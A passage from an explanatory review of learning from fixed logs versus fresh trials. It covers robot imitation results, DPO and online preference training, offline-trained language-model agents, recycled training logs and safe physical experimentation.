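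In a simulated kitchen with only 19 demonstrations, all successful, the clone succeeded 69% of the time and the new method 91% after 300,000 steps. Conservative Q-learning reached 6% and its calibrated successor 23%, which fits the earlier finding that value-based methods learn little about bad actions from expert logs. A different competitor opened a simulated door 100% of the time, compared with 87% for the new method, but it used movements that exploit the simulator and would not work on a real robot.

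### Recorded answers and a language model's own answers

The choice between a log and fresh experience now comes up most often in training language models. The prompt is the state, and a whole answer can count as one action. Supervised fine-tuning is cloning, because the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. If developers keep only the correct answers, fine-tuning becomes similar to reinforcement learning. When the recorded answers come from the current model and a correct one earns a reward of 1, the first update is on average the same in both methods. Later updates differ because the model has changed and the recorded answers no longer come from its current version.

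Preference training uses comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of such pairs, with the loss

−log σ(β[log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the model before this training, β a chosen constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. In the online alternative, a separate reward model learns from the same pairs. The language model then writes new answers, receives scores for them, and pays a penalty for departing from π₀.

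In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that the two methods need different coverage, although many researchers had regarded them as equivalent because both derive from the same objective. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, "clear", "vague" and "odd", which the original model gives with probabilities of 50%, 49.99% and 0.01%. If the recorded pairs compare only "clear" with "vague", the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the trained model's probabilities for those two answers. A model that answers "clear" 75% of the time and "vague" 25% therefore has the same loss as one that answers "clear" 3% of the time, "vague" 1% and "odd" 96%.

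The online method can tell these models apart because it samples their answers. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is about 0.13 for the first model and 8.7 for the second. The online method therefore needs good coverage only of models that stay fairly close to the original. DPO's guarantee requires the original model to give every possible answer a probability above some fixed minimum. If an answer has 100 word pieces, with 50,000 choices for each, at least one answer must have a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁶⁹, so no useful minimum exists.

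A method can still work when its guarantee doesn't hold. If both recorded answers are poor, a network that generalises well may move probability to a better answer that nobody recorded, and Song and colleagues show that DPO can benefit from this. They also tested a compromise that trains on the recorded pairs but samples the model's own answers, without new ratings, to control how far it moves from the original model. This compromise did better than DPO at summarising and on general chat tests.

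New answers do not always provide new information about rewards. In the online method above, the score for "odd" is still a guess, since no person compared it with anything. The method helps by detecting where the model has moved and holding it back. When a program can check a mathematical result or run code, each new answer also receives a true reward, so training can reveal that an unusual answer is right.

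### Agents trained on fixed records

Language models that use tools or web pages make many decisions in a row, so training them raises the older problems of drift and missing actions. Several groups reported in 2026 that such agents can learn a lot from fixed records.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) begins by training a model to imitate expert records. At each recorded step, it then has the current model propose four actions, discards any that match the expert's, and marks the most probable of the rest as rejected. Nobody carries these actions out. The table gives success rates on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop for models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

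| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Cloning with the records in several formats | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |

For the largest model, the difference between the last two rows is within the variation between runs. A training step took 1.6 times as long with the offline method as with cloning, and 13.6 times as long with the online method. The extra formats alone added little, so most of the gain over cloning came from the comparison with the model's own likely mistakes.

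The method treats the expert's action as right and any other action as wrong. On the log of 100 trips, it would mark "fast" as a mistake in each of the 50 visits where the traveller went slow. Chen and Yuille acknowledge a second limit, which is that the method makes all its comparisons in states from the expert's records, so the model gets no data on where its own mistakes would lead. They recommend online training for tasks that need exploration far beyond the records.

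*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller that tells it when to look something up, check its work, revise or submit. The controller learns to imitate recorded runs, with more weight on those that scored above the average for the same task. Scores rose by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted version of the shop tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. The training used rewards, and some of the runs came from a deliberately exploratory controller, so the data could support improvement better than a record of routine behaviour would. Each area had only 20 held-out test tasks, and Yi and Song used their own marking scheme for the shop and database tasks. They state that the method can strengthen useful patterns in the data but cannot directly learn strategies that the data lack.

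### Can logs from strong models replace practice?

The best argument for learning from logs is that today's models produce very good ones. A training run leaves hundreds of thousands of scored answers, both right and wrong, from successive versions of a model. Such a log has much of the variety that a record of one fixed policy lacks. Sheng and colleagues showed that cloning an improving model's answers in order can reproduce its progress.

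In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three specialist models online, for mathematics, coding and following instructions, and kept about 800,000 of the specialists' answers. They then trained one general model on 140,000 of these answers, half of them correct. For comparison, another copy of the model wrote its own answers and the specialists graded every token, much as an expert labels the learner's states in DAgger.

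| Test | Recorded answers | Own answers, graded by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Following instructions, strict marking (IFEval) | 64.3% | 67.8% |

Training on the recorded answers was about five times as fast as training through practice, and it preserved more variety. After the researchers removed duplicates from the coding data, the offline model solved 88.3% of the short programming tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 79.2% for the model that practised.

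These results are a good reason to keep logs, but the logs came from the specialists' online training, and the fivefold saving does not count that training. The general models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and both were behind on instructions, where one score for a whole answer gives less guidance than a grade for each piece. Recycling saves later models from repeating earlier models' trials, but if no earlier model solved a problem, the logs don't contain its solution and it still has to be found.

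### Keeping trials safe

Most robotics groups have their robots practise in rounds. The policy stays fixed while the robot collects a batch of attempts. The developers then train a new version offline and test it before it replaces the old one. The review *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this cycle for large robot models, and recommends reporting the number of physical attempts, human interventions and safety incidents alongside success rates. It allows learned simulators for screening candidate policies, but not as a substitute for real measurements and independent safety mechanisms.

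Staying close to a competent starting policy also limits damage during training. While Dodeja and colleagues trained a competing method to insert the peg, the arm twice pressed so hard against the board that the robot shut down, even though they had carefully tuned its controller. Their own method, which starts from the clone's values and includes a cloning term, had no such incident, but the cloning term sometimes keeps a policy from reaching perfect success. Two incidents are too few to establish how much safer their method is.

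Some machines cannot easily accept even one experimental action. A factory device that aligns lenses may follow a script that keeps track of its own progress, and an unexpected movement can force the script to start again. *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch, 2026) keeps the script running and inserts only shortcuts. If the script moved a lens 3 units right, 1 left and 2 right, the shortcut is a single movement of 4 to the right. When movements add up exactly and the script always gets closer to the target, the shortcut is certain to help. If the machine distorts movements, the shortcut helps only when the expected gain outweighs the possible error. The device then records better data during ordinary work, without random trials.

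People still do much of the remaining work. In both robot studies, someone had to judge the attempts and put the objects back. A failed attempt at folding a shirt takes only a few minutes, so a robot can make hundreds of them. A patient can't be returned to their starting condition after a failed treatment, and the earlier calculation for "untried" showed how quickly a serious harm raises the number of later cases needed to justify one trial. The vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho therefore compares two thresholds fixed in advance, and does not let a program explore by trying different treatments on patients.
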